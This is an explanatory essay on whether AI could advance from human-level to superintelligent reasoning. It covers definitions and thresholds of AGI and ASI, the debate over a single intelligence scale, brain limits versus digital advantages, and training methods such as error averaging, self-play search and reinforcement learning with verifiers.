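# Whether artificial intelligence could go from human-level to far-beyond-human reasoning, and what that would require

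## What "human-level" and "far beyond human" mean

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an artificial system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) means a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all the tasks people care about. Researchers disagree about whether human-level AI would go on to become superintelligent, how quickly, and by what means. Proposed routes include faster hardware, learning that goes past human teachers, new designs, large groups of cooperating copies, and AI systems that help build better ones. How plausible each route looks depends partly on how far above human level a system would have to get.

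*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea of machines far beyond human intelligence to the mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, who defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good thought such a machine would design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he also guessed that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which has held up well. His definition compares the machine only with individuals, so a machine could out-think the cleverest person alive in every field and still be less capable than a large company or a scientific community.

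### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, which would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence gets its power from large numbers of smaller minds. Bostrom imagines a planet with Earth's communication technology and a million times Earth's population, where hundreds of thousands of people of Einstein's calibre would be working at once. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, with a lead over humans at least as large as the lead humans have over chimpanzees.

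AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that ordinary companies help to tell these apart. A company can design every part of a smartphone because the job splits into pieces that one person can handle. It could not write an operating system in one minute, however many people it hired. Ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered Einstein's theory of general relativity.

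That last example is a thought experiment, and the evidence for differences in quality is weaker than the evidence that speed and numbers matter. Bostrom's main support comes from animals. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains, and even intensively trained chimpanzees and dolphins fall far short of human abilities, so the difference seems to lie in how the human brain is built. This is a decent argument that quality varies below the human level, but it doesn't show that there is as much room above it.

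The forms also overlap. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to that part of the book, uses the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel finish only a little sooner than one. A fast enough mind could therefore replace most groups by doing each member's work in turn, although a group may have a variety of knowledge that one mind lacks. Bostrom adds that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so given enough time they can all achieve the same things.

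"Transcendental intelligence" is a looser term for intelligence so far beyond ours that it might differ in kind. The term is unrelated to Kant's use of "transcendental" and has no defined threshold. The closest of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence is quality superintelligence, but a mind could be vastly smarter than any person and still have thoughts that people could follow if someone explained them slowly.

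### Where the thresholds lie

Words like "far" and "vastly" are imprecise. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) try to be more specific. They put AGI at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many of them, since current models already are.

Their threshold for ASI is much higher. In virtually all fields, the system must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and culture of 2010. It should also finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. For a group of 30,000 experts, that means doing the equivalent of 300,000 person-years of skilled work in one year. AlphaFold does not qualify because its superhuman ability is limited to predicting the shapes of proteins. A system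 that matched human experts in every field but did not surpass them would fall between the two thresholds.

The date of 2010 is needed because any threshold relative to humans moves as human tools improve. People can do more with textbooks, computers and search engines than without them. If the experts may use whatever exists at the time, every better AI model raises the bar for ASI, because the experts can use that model too. In the extreme case, no system could ever pass, because the humans could build a superintelligence and give it the problem. Bostrom addressed the same difficulty by fixing the human baseline at 2014, and remarked that present-day humanity might look close to superintelligent from the perspective of the Pleistocene.

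"Human-level" is hard to define partly because of tools, but also because people change their minds about which abilities count. Using a fixed date for the comparison does not solve this second problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recall that mastery of chess was considered a pinnacle of human intellect until machines achieved it, and then it no longer seemed enough.

Genewein and colleagues consider a definition with no date, under which a system is an ASI once adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference to its performance. They set it aside, partly because the bar might be much higher, since people working with a powerful AI might go on adding something for a long time. The dated version requires a comparison that nobody can run. For example, they list among the AI results of 2026 a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up" in finite time under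 an outside force. There is no way to check whether thirty thousand mathematicians, with the libraries and computers of 2010 and ten years to spend, would have found it. The threshold is therefore useful as a sense of scale, about that of an entire specialised research field, rather than as a practical test.

### A measure without humans in it

One way out is to define intelligence without mentioning people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

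$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π is the agent: any rule, in a person or a machine, that takes everything observed so far and picks the next action.
- μ is one environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The reward is a number that tells the agent how well it is doing.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
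- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2 to the power of −K(μ) is the weight of that environment in the total. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about one in a million.
- Σ says to add up weight times reward over all the environments, and Υ is the resulting score.

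The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that follows this principle will do well in simple environments, which carry most of the weight.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the measure with a game that gives a reward only when the player's move differs from its previous one. A basic learner that keeps a table of which move has earned the most reward after each observation never learns to alternate, because the table doesn't include its own last move. A learner that also remembers its recent moves learns to alternate and does better in every other game where the past matters, so its score is higher. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and little elsewhere, so Legg and Hutter rank it below even the learner with the simple table.

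The formula has serious defects as a measure. No program can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate an exact score for a person or a machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two further problems. First, the score depends on the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer whose programs set the lengths. Legg and Hutter had already argued that switching machines changes K by at most a constant, and that this constant is small for reasonable choices. But K is in an exponent, so a constant of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of a million. The second problem is that the score heavily favours simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but performance on the rest almost completely determines the score.

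The general picture still holds. Ability lies on a continuum, and at the top is AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score but that no real computer can run. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the measure this way, to ground thresholds they draw informally. They also suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of present and future human interest. That is sensible, but it makes the measure depend on human preferences again.

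### Whether minds fit on one scale

All of this assumes that "more intelligent" means something, which Kevin Kelly denied in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). He compared the usual picture of intelligence to a ladder, with animals on the lower rungs and AI climbing past us, and argued that no such ladder exists. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each has its own mix of abilities. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless and that AI is better understood as alien than as superior.

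Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this case more carefully. They accept that intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and that it can be more or less general. But they reject reducing it to one number, because that requires dividing the world into kinds of task and deciding how much each one counts. One scheme might give a system a general intelligence of 3.56, and another scheme, about as plausible, would give something very different. The doubts about the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's formula are a fairly good example of this problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and below human level in others, with odd errors even where it excels. They would drop the categories of AGI and superintelligence.

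*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a Princeton CITP blog post, replies to Kelly with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills, and there may be no correct way to weigh them. Every major-league centre fielder is still vastly better than the post's author, because each is far better at every one of those skills. More generally, if one mind does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it scores higher under any weighting that gives every task some weight.

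A commenter under the Princeton CITP post objected that we know the component skills of playing centre field but not those of intelligence. The objection matters if an unlisted component turns out to be important. It has less force against a definition of ASI in terms of tasks, since people can compare results on a task without knowing which mental faculties produced them. That definition covers "virtually all" tasks, which allows exceptions. If humans remain better at even one task, some weighting of tasks will still rank them higher overall, but only by putting nearly all the weight on the few tasks where they are better.

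Kelly also argued that engineering always involves trade-offs and that a general-purpose mind cannot outperform specialised ones at their own jobs. That may be true, but superintelligence would still be possible, because a general system could be worse than the best specialised programs at chess and protein problems and still be better than people at both.

### The uneven abilities of late 2026

Present systems are nowhere near that kind of dominance, and they illustrate well what Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe. "Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects. An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal by itself, usually with tools. The index is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared, but that figure is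 out of date for the models of late 2026.

In the same year that AI produced the proof about fluid flow, Chilson and Schwitzgebel noted that AI systems still struggle to interpret everyday visual scenes reliably and to handle objects deftly, which ordinary people do without effort. The meaning of a test score also depends on which people the AI is compared with. The Remote Labor Index compares an agent with a single professional, so even a perfect score would not show that the agent could beat large groups of experts. A middling score might still be a pass against the median person, since most people could not do a professional's freelance job to a professional's standard either. Whether a system with such uneven abilities is "smarter than a human" depends on which reasonable weighting of those abilities is used, and the critics of the single scale are right on that point about the AI of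 2026.

Some of the unevenness probably comes from how developers make these models. In the first stage, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of mostly human-made text, code and images. Training makes small adjustments to the network's internal numbers after its errors, and the network learns language, facts and a good deal of human reasoning. The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model attempts many problems, something scores the attempts, and training makes the kind that scored well more likely. Scoring is easiest where there is a verifier, a procedure such as a proof checker or a test suite that automatically checks whether an answer is right. Verifiers exist for mathematics and programming but not for much freelance work. After training, the model can still do better by using more computation on each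 answer, called test-time compute, for example to reason for longer or make several attempts. Users can often choose how much it uses. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the release of Claude Fable 5, lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max.

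## Why the human brain need not set the ceiling

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), divided the argument for AI beyond human level into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where the argument fails. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person. The extension premise is that AI more intelligent than the cleverest person will follow within decades. The amplification premise is that there will then be AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each premise assumes that no war, shortage of resources or decision to stop gets in the way.

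Amplification relies on Good's idea of machines that design better machines. Equivalence and extension alone would show that the brain does not set the ceiling.

Chalmers argues for equivalence mainly from brain emulation, a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a brain's behaviour. If the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it that closely, then human-level AI is possible. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people ought to be able to produce it faster. He gave this argument a smaller role in a later reply to critics, also called *The Singularity*, because intelligence may evolve extremely rarely, and anyone who asks how often it evolves necessarily lives on a planet where it did.

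### Methods that extend and methods that do not

Chalmers calls a method of making intelligent systems "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, people can by definition improve it to produce AI beyond human level. So the premise depends on whether the first method to reach human level will be extendible.

Biological reproduction fails this test. It reliably produces human-level intelligence, but there is no obvious way to improve it so that every baby becomes a genius. Brain emulation also fails, because once an emulation behaves like the original, greater accuracy does not make it more intelligent. It could still help indirectly, because researchers could run the emulation faster, alter it and learn from the results. Chalmers thinks that ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution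 pass. Programmers can nearly always improve a program, and they can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer.

Today's language models are harder to classify than that list suggests. They come from machine learning, but pretraining teaches them to predict what people write, and a perfect predictor of human writing would be much like an emulation. If Anyone Builds It's *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* says researchers will probably overcome the remaining obstacles, but on whether small changes to current techniques would be enough, it says "It isn't clear."

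Chalmers defends the extension premise against the objection that humans are already at a limit, either because no greater intelligence is possible or because there is no easy path from minds like ours to better ones. He replies that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to hit an upper bound. Minds can also vary in so many ways that a dead end in every direction seems unlikely, and a designer, unlike evolution, can jump to a distant design without passing through the intermediate steps. These arguments are plausible, but they rest on judgments about what would be surprising rather than on measurements.

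Two critics raised more formal objections to the argument. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that a small, finite extension is enough to get past human level, which seems right. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class. But mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still belong to that class.

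### The brain as a piece of engineering

The brain's physical limits are a more direct reason to doubt that it is the best possible thinking machine. It has to fit in a skull and run on the energy a body can supply. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives its size as roughly 80 billion neurons in 1,200 cubic centimetres, and *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* puts its power use at about 20 watts.

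The brain is also slow. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* (excerpted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*) that neurons peak at about 200 signals a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Anything the brain does in under a second can therefore use at most about a hundred sequential steps, and it compensates by doing a vast number of things in parallel. Signal speed also limits the brain's size. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, so a brain must be under about 60 centimetres across for a signal to cross it and return within ten milliseconds. An electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet and still meet that time limit.

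Some neurons fire faster than Bostrom's figure. *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex* reports a top average rate of 338 signals a second in human brain tissue, with brief peaks of 453. But most neurons fire far less often, typically averaging between 0.1 and 1.4 signals a second in the living human cortex, according to *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain*.

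The factor of ten million is misleading because one signal from a neuron does much more than one tick of a processor. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, allows for this by supposing that a thousand transistor operations do the work of one neural signal. With Bostrom's figures, that leaves the machine 10,000 times faster. Nobody knows the right number of operations, and if it were a million in sequence, the advantage would be only tenfold.

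The brain is much more energy-efficient than today's computers. By one definition, it performs the equivalent of at least 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* compares it with Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer, which performs about 17 times as many operations but uses over a million times as much power. The paper concludes that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because it would need more energy than civilisation can supply. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to simulate a brain in detail on present chips. It matters less for systems that get the same results another way, as chess programs do without simulating a grandmaster's neurons. A machine can also use more power than a brain does, and a one-gigawatt data centre draws as much as 50 million brains.

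People are also slow at passing on what they know. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister surveyed tasks that included typing, memorising digits and solving Rubik's cubes, and found that people manage about 10 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this counts only information that changes the result, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, according to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, so the lower figure describes a bottleneck rather than everything the brain does. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, which would take three years to send at 10 bits a second without a break.

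### Six advantages of digital systems

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital systems have over biological ones. The table compares these with the brain's limits, mostly using Bostrom's figures.

| Advantage | The brain | A digital system |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | About 10 bits a second on everyday tasks | Present language models take in several books in seconds |
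| Internal processing speed | At most about a hundred steps in sequence in a second | More computing power allows faster reasoning or more parallel work |
| Working memory and memorisation | Four or five items at once | Present models have memorised large parts of the internet |
| Independence from particular hardware | One body, and a brain that starts to decay after a few decades | The system can move to a better computer, perhaps while running |
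| Exact copying | A child is born with none of its parents' learning | A copy keeps everything the original learned, and people can stop and restart it |
| Sharing of experience | Long periods of teaching | Copies can pool raw records, or the adjustments that training makes to their internal numbers |

All six grow with computing power. People benefit from better computers as well, but they cannot add working memory to their own heads.

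The last advantage has limits. Bostrom notes that minds can swap memories directly only if they store them in the same format, so copies of one system can do this, but not necessarily two different AIs. Genewein and colleagues add that a record of someone else's actions is sometimes not enough to learn how to make good decisions, because it may not show what caused what.

### What falling costs would do

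Copying becomes important when each copy is cheap to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI system falls at least fourfold a year. Each year, better hardware means a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, and better algorithms cut the computing needed to about a third of what it was the year before. They multiply 1.5 by 3 to get 4.5, then round down to 4.

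Suppose a laboratory can afford to run 100 copies of a system that works as well as one human expert. After *t* years, the same budget pays for

$$N(t) = 100 \times 4^{t}$$

copies. That is 25,600 after four years, which is already about the size of the expert group in Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI. After five years it is 102,400, about 1,000 times the original number, and after ten years it is about 105 million, or a million times. The price of an hour of human expertise doesn't fall like this. Even if AI stopped improving at the level of one good expert, it would soon be available in numbers that no profession could match.

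The result depends heavily on how fast costs fall. If they only halved each year, the same budget would pay for 32 times as many copies after five years and about 1,000 times as many after ten. Hardware has improved steadily for six decades, but the evidence on the cost of running models covers only a few years. Since 2023, the prices that AI companies charge for a given level of performance have fallen even faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year in the estimates that Genewein and colleagues cite, though some of that drop comes from competition between sellers. Better systems might also need much more computing per copy, and their owners might prefer to use their computing for research.

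The calculation also gives only the number of copies. Each copy is as capable in the tenth year as in the first, and cheaper computing does not necessarily make any one copy think faster. How much 100 million copies could achieve together would depend on how well they divided up the work.

### How long AI has taken to cross the human range

If human level were a natural ceiling, AI progress on particular tasks should slow or stop around there. The research group AI Impacts has dated when AI crossed the range of human performance on several tasks. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) has companion pages on Go, by Katja Grace (2020); StarCraft (2020); diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs; and ImageNet (2020), a test of sorting photographs into categories.

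| Task | Range crossed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) to better than any human (2006) | about 49 |
| Go | Beginner (before 1987) to better than any human (2017) | over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | about 21 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert to expert | about 10 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person (2012) to trained person (2015) | 3 |

Computer chess shows no sign of a ceiling at the human level. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, a beginner has about 800 points and the human record is 2,882. By 2020 the best program had 3,558. The early ratings come from poor sources, and ratings for programs and people may not be fully comparable, but the lead is so large that these problems hardly matter. Tests of diagnosing diabetic retinopathy could not show such a lead, because they use the pooled opinions of experts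 as the correct answers.

However, Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, found that AI took about four decades to cross the range of human ability in chess, roughly up to Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov, and about two decades in backgammon. She concluded that general AI would probably also take some time to get from minimal competence to the level of an AI researcher.

Grace also gave a reason why it might not. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware. At that rate, a program would need 35 to 70 doublings to go from beginner to the human record through hardware alone. Her very rough estimate for human brains was 300 points per doubling in size, so they would need only about seven doublings to cover the same range. She based this on the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence, so it is little more than a guess. A commenter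 on her post raised a better objection to using chess as a guide. The best players have trained for years, so much of the gap between them and beginners may come from practice rather than general intelligence.

AI has passed human performance much more quickly on recent tests. When researchers built GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, in late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Models passed the experts within about a year, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). In May 2025, "ARC-AGI-2", by Chollet and colleagues, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the reasoning test of the same name. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

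These numbers are not directly comparable with the four or five decades for chess, because the chess figure runs from a novice to the best player in history, while the GPQA figure starts not far below the experts and ends just above their average. The 100% listed for people on ARC-AGI-2 means only that at least two people solved at least part of each task, as *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains, and possibly no single person could get full marks. The measured time also depends on the starting date. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that, after years of gradual improvement, Go programs took six months to go from never having won a professional game to beating the champion Lee Sedol.

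AI progress has probably accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration that coincides with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically. Progress may have been slower elsewhere. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, human experts still won most comparisons against the best model of 2025, although models had roughly tripled their score in one generation. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) found that AI's abilities were similarly uneven in summer 2026. AI had reached about the level of a skilled generalist in agentic work, and had probably passed average people but not experts in fluid intelligence.

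### Whether speed and copies add depth

Speeding up or copying a human-level mind would not obviously make it reason more deeply. Chalmers accepts this, and does not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence. A million copies of one average physicist might still not discover general relativity. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop near human level, but they qualify this with "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations".

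Chess suggests that greater speed can produce deeper reasoning. A program on faster hardware follows the same rules but can look further ahead in the time allowed, so it finds better moves. Each doubling of speed gave a small gain of about 60 rating points, enough for an expected score of about 59% against the slower version. The gain also depended on chess being a game in which looking further ahead reliably helps.

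Other digital advantages could change the quality of thought more directly. Bostrom suggests that a mind with a much larger working memory might see complex relationships that people have to work out by slow calculation. He also points out that vision feels effortless only because the brain has dedicated machinery for it, and that an artificial mind could have similar machinery for engineering or programming. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* divides expertise into mental simulation and pattern recognition, and argues that AI could improve substantially on people and perhaps master fields now too hard for them. These are reasonable arguments about what is possible, but they do not show how to build such a mind. Current models can already take in several books in seconds, yet their abilities are still uneven, so a large memory is not enough by itself.

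Neil Lawrence, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, argues that people form deep models of the world and of each other because they communicate so slowly. They have to compress what they know into abstractions to plan or explain anything. A machine that can send and receive everything in full has less need to do this, and might never learn to. On this view, removing the brain's limits could remove one of the causes of its depth. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human data do seem able to reason with human abstractions, but are unsure whether that solves the problem. Training on human data would at least give a machine the abstractions people already have, but the machine would probably need some better ones to think more deeply than people.

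## How a system trained on human work can surpass it

Language models are first trained to imitate human writing, and a perfect imitator would write only as well as people do. But developers can take a system past the people it learned from by averaging out their mistakes, by having it search for better answers and learn from what it finds, or by rewarding it whenever an automatic check accepts its answer. Each method works only under certain conditions, which are sometimes hard to meet.

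### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose five advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so that one adviser's error makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right whenever at least three of the five are right, which has a probability of

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68$$

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four advisers are right. With 101 such advisers, the majority is right about 98% of the time, even though no single adviser has improved.

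*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can do the same with the people in its training data. The paper uses "transcendence" to mean scoring higher than the best of the experts who produced that data. Its first theorem supports the objection. If each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, a perfect imitator's probability of giving each answer is the average of the experts' probabilities. Its expected score is therefore the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

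A model trained to imitate experts can avoid many of their mistakes if its temperature is lowered. Temperature is a setting that controls how the model picks among possible answers. At a temperature of 1, it gives each answer with the probability it learned in training. As the temperature falls towards zero, it gives the most likely answer more and more often. If 60% of players choose the best move in a chess position and the rest make various blunders, a model that imitates them exactly blunders 40% of the time, but the same model at a temperature near zero almost never does. Lowering the temperature therefore works like a vote among the experts. By the theorem for this case, a low enough temperature takes the model past its best expert if and only if always choosing the most likely answer would.

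To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained three small language models on human chess games from the website Lichess, using only players rated up to 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The data contained only the written moves, with no picture of the board and no rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models reached a rating of around 1500 against the chess program Stockfish. Most of the improvement came from a few positions. This makes sense if weak players mostly choose reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

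The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. *Transcendence* suggests this is because a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random errors, whereas random errors don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000 players. The stronger players' moves varied less, which fits this explanation, but three models are limited evidence. The paper also warns that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts can't.

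In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues studied when the effect holds. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, had simulated experts write about them, and trained a small model on the result. In one test, 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and were wrong about the rest, yet the model got over 80% right. Averaging worked even though the experts were usually wrong, because their errors were scattered at random, so the right answer was still the most common one.

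Abreu and colleagues also describe two ways a model could outperform every expert without relying on independent errors. If people write mostly about what they know, as lawyers do about law, a model can learn each subject from those who know it, even if everyone else shares a misconception about it. A model might also combine facts that no single expert holds. If one expert knows which town a person was born in and another knows which country the town is in, the model could work out the person's country of birth. This second route matters more for superintelligence because the answer appears nowhere in the data, though joining two facts is much easier than making a discovery.

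### What shared mistakes do

The calculation for the 101 advisers fails if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose they all give the same wrong answer to 30% of the questions, and on the rest each is independently right six times out of seven. Each adviser is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only about 70% of the time, and adding more advisers does not help.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula for how much the share of advisers who are right varies from question to question:

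$$\text{variance} = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl(1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

Here *p* is each adviser's chance of being right, *N* is the number of advisers, and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for independent advisers to 1 for identical ones. With 101 advisers and a correlation of only 0.2, the last bracket equals 21, so the share varies as much as it would with 101/21, or about five, independent advisers.

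AI models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate models shared wrong answers more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models in one comparison failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%.

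Averaging can remove mistakes that differ from person to person, but it leaves the mistakes people share and cannot supply anything that nobody has worked out yet.

### Searching for better answers and learning from them

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with no human games at all. Its method is a loop:

1. A neural network takes a position and produces a first guess at which moves are promising, together with a forecast of who will win.
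2. The program looks ahead through several hundred continuations. It uses the network's guesses to decide which to explore and its forecasts to judge the positions they lead to. The move that comes out of this search is usually better than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules determine who won.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guess moves closer to the choice that the search made, and its forecast closer to the actual result.
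5. The loop starts again with the improved network, which makes the next search better too.

Distillation means training a network to produce in one step what a slower process or a stronger system worked out. Something similar happens when a chess player learns to see at a glance what once took minutes to calculate.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues measured how much search helped AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version that played only Go. The full program had a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,055 for its network without search. The researchers also trained a similar network to imitate human experts. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did but played worse, which is good evidence that predicting people and playing well are different goals.

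This loop has no built-in limit at human level, because its corrections come from the rules of the game and from who wins. But most other work lacks Go's perfect simulator and undisputed winner. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point to two further differences for language models. The number of possible responses is vastly larger than the number of moves in Go, so a system starting from nothing would almost never find a good one. Developers therefore start from a pretrained model, but pretraining may then keep its answers close to the kinds people already give.

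### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

Reinforcement learning with a verifier needs no elaborate search. In a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward *r* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here *r̄* is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. If two attempts out of eight are right, *r̄* is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. But if all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model then learns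 nothing from that problem, even though it most needs to learn from the hardest problems.

Researchers disagree about whether this training adds ability or only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. They usually measure the difference with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts will almost always fail if it gets only one attempt, but with 256 attempts its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%.

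Yue and colleagues used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows their results for a model with seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), tested on the mathematics problems they used to train it.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

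After reinforcement learning, the model was four times as likely to solve a problem on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts it solved slightly fewer problems than before. On new problems of the same kind, the share it solved in one attempt rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. In another comparison, on a competition with 30 problems, the base model, which had no reinforcement learning, solved 23 with many attempts. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training of this kind concentrates a model on a few successful approaches and loses some rarer ones, without adding new ones.

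If that is right, a better way of drawing answers from the base model should work as well as further training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer, favouring versions to which the base model assigns a high probability. The method nearly matched reinforcement learning on several tests.

### Replies to Yue and colleagues

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure that checks the reasoning as well as the answer, because a model with 256 attempts can sometimes reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues had already partly addressed this reasonable worry. They read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one set and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found the same pattern in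 programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

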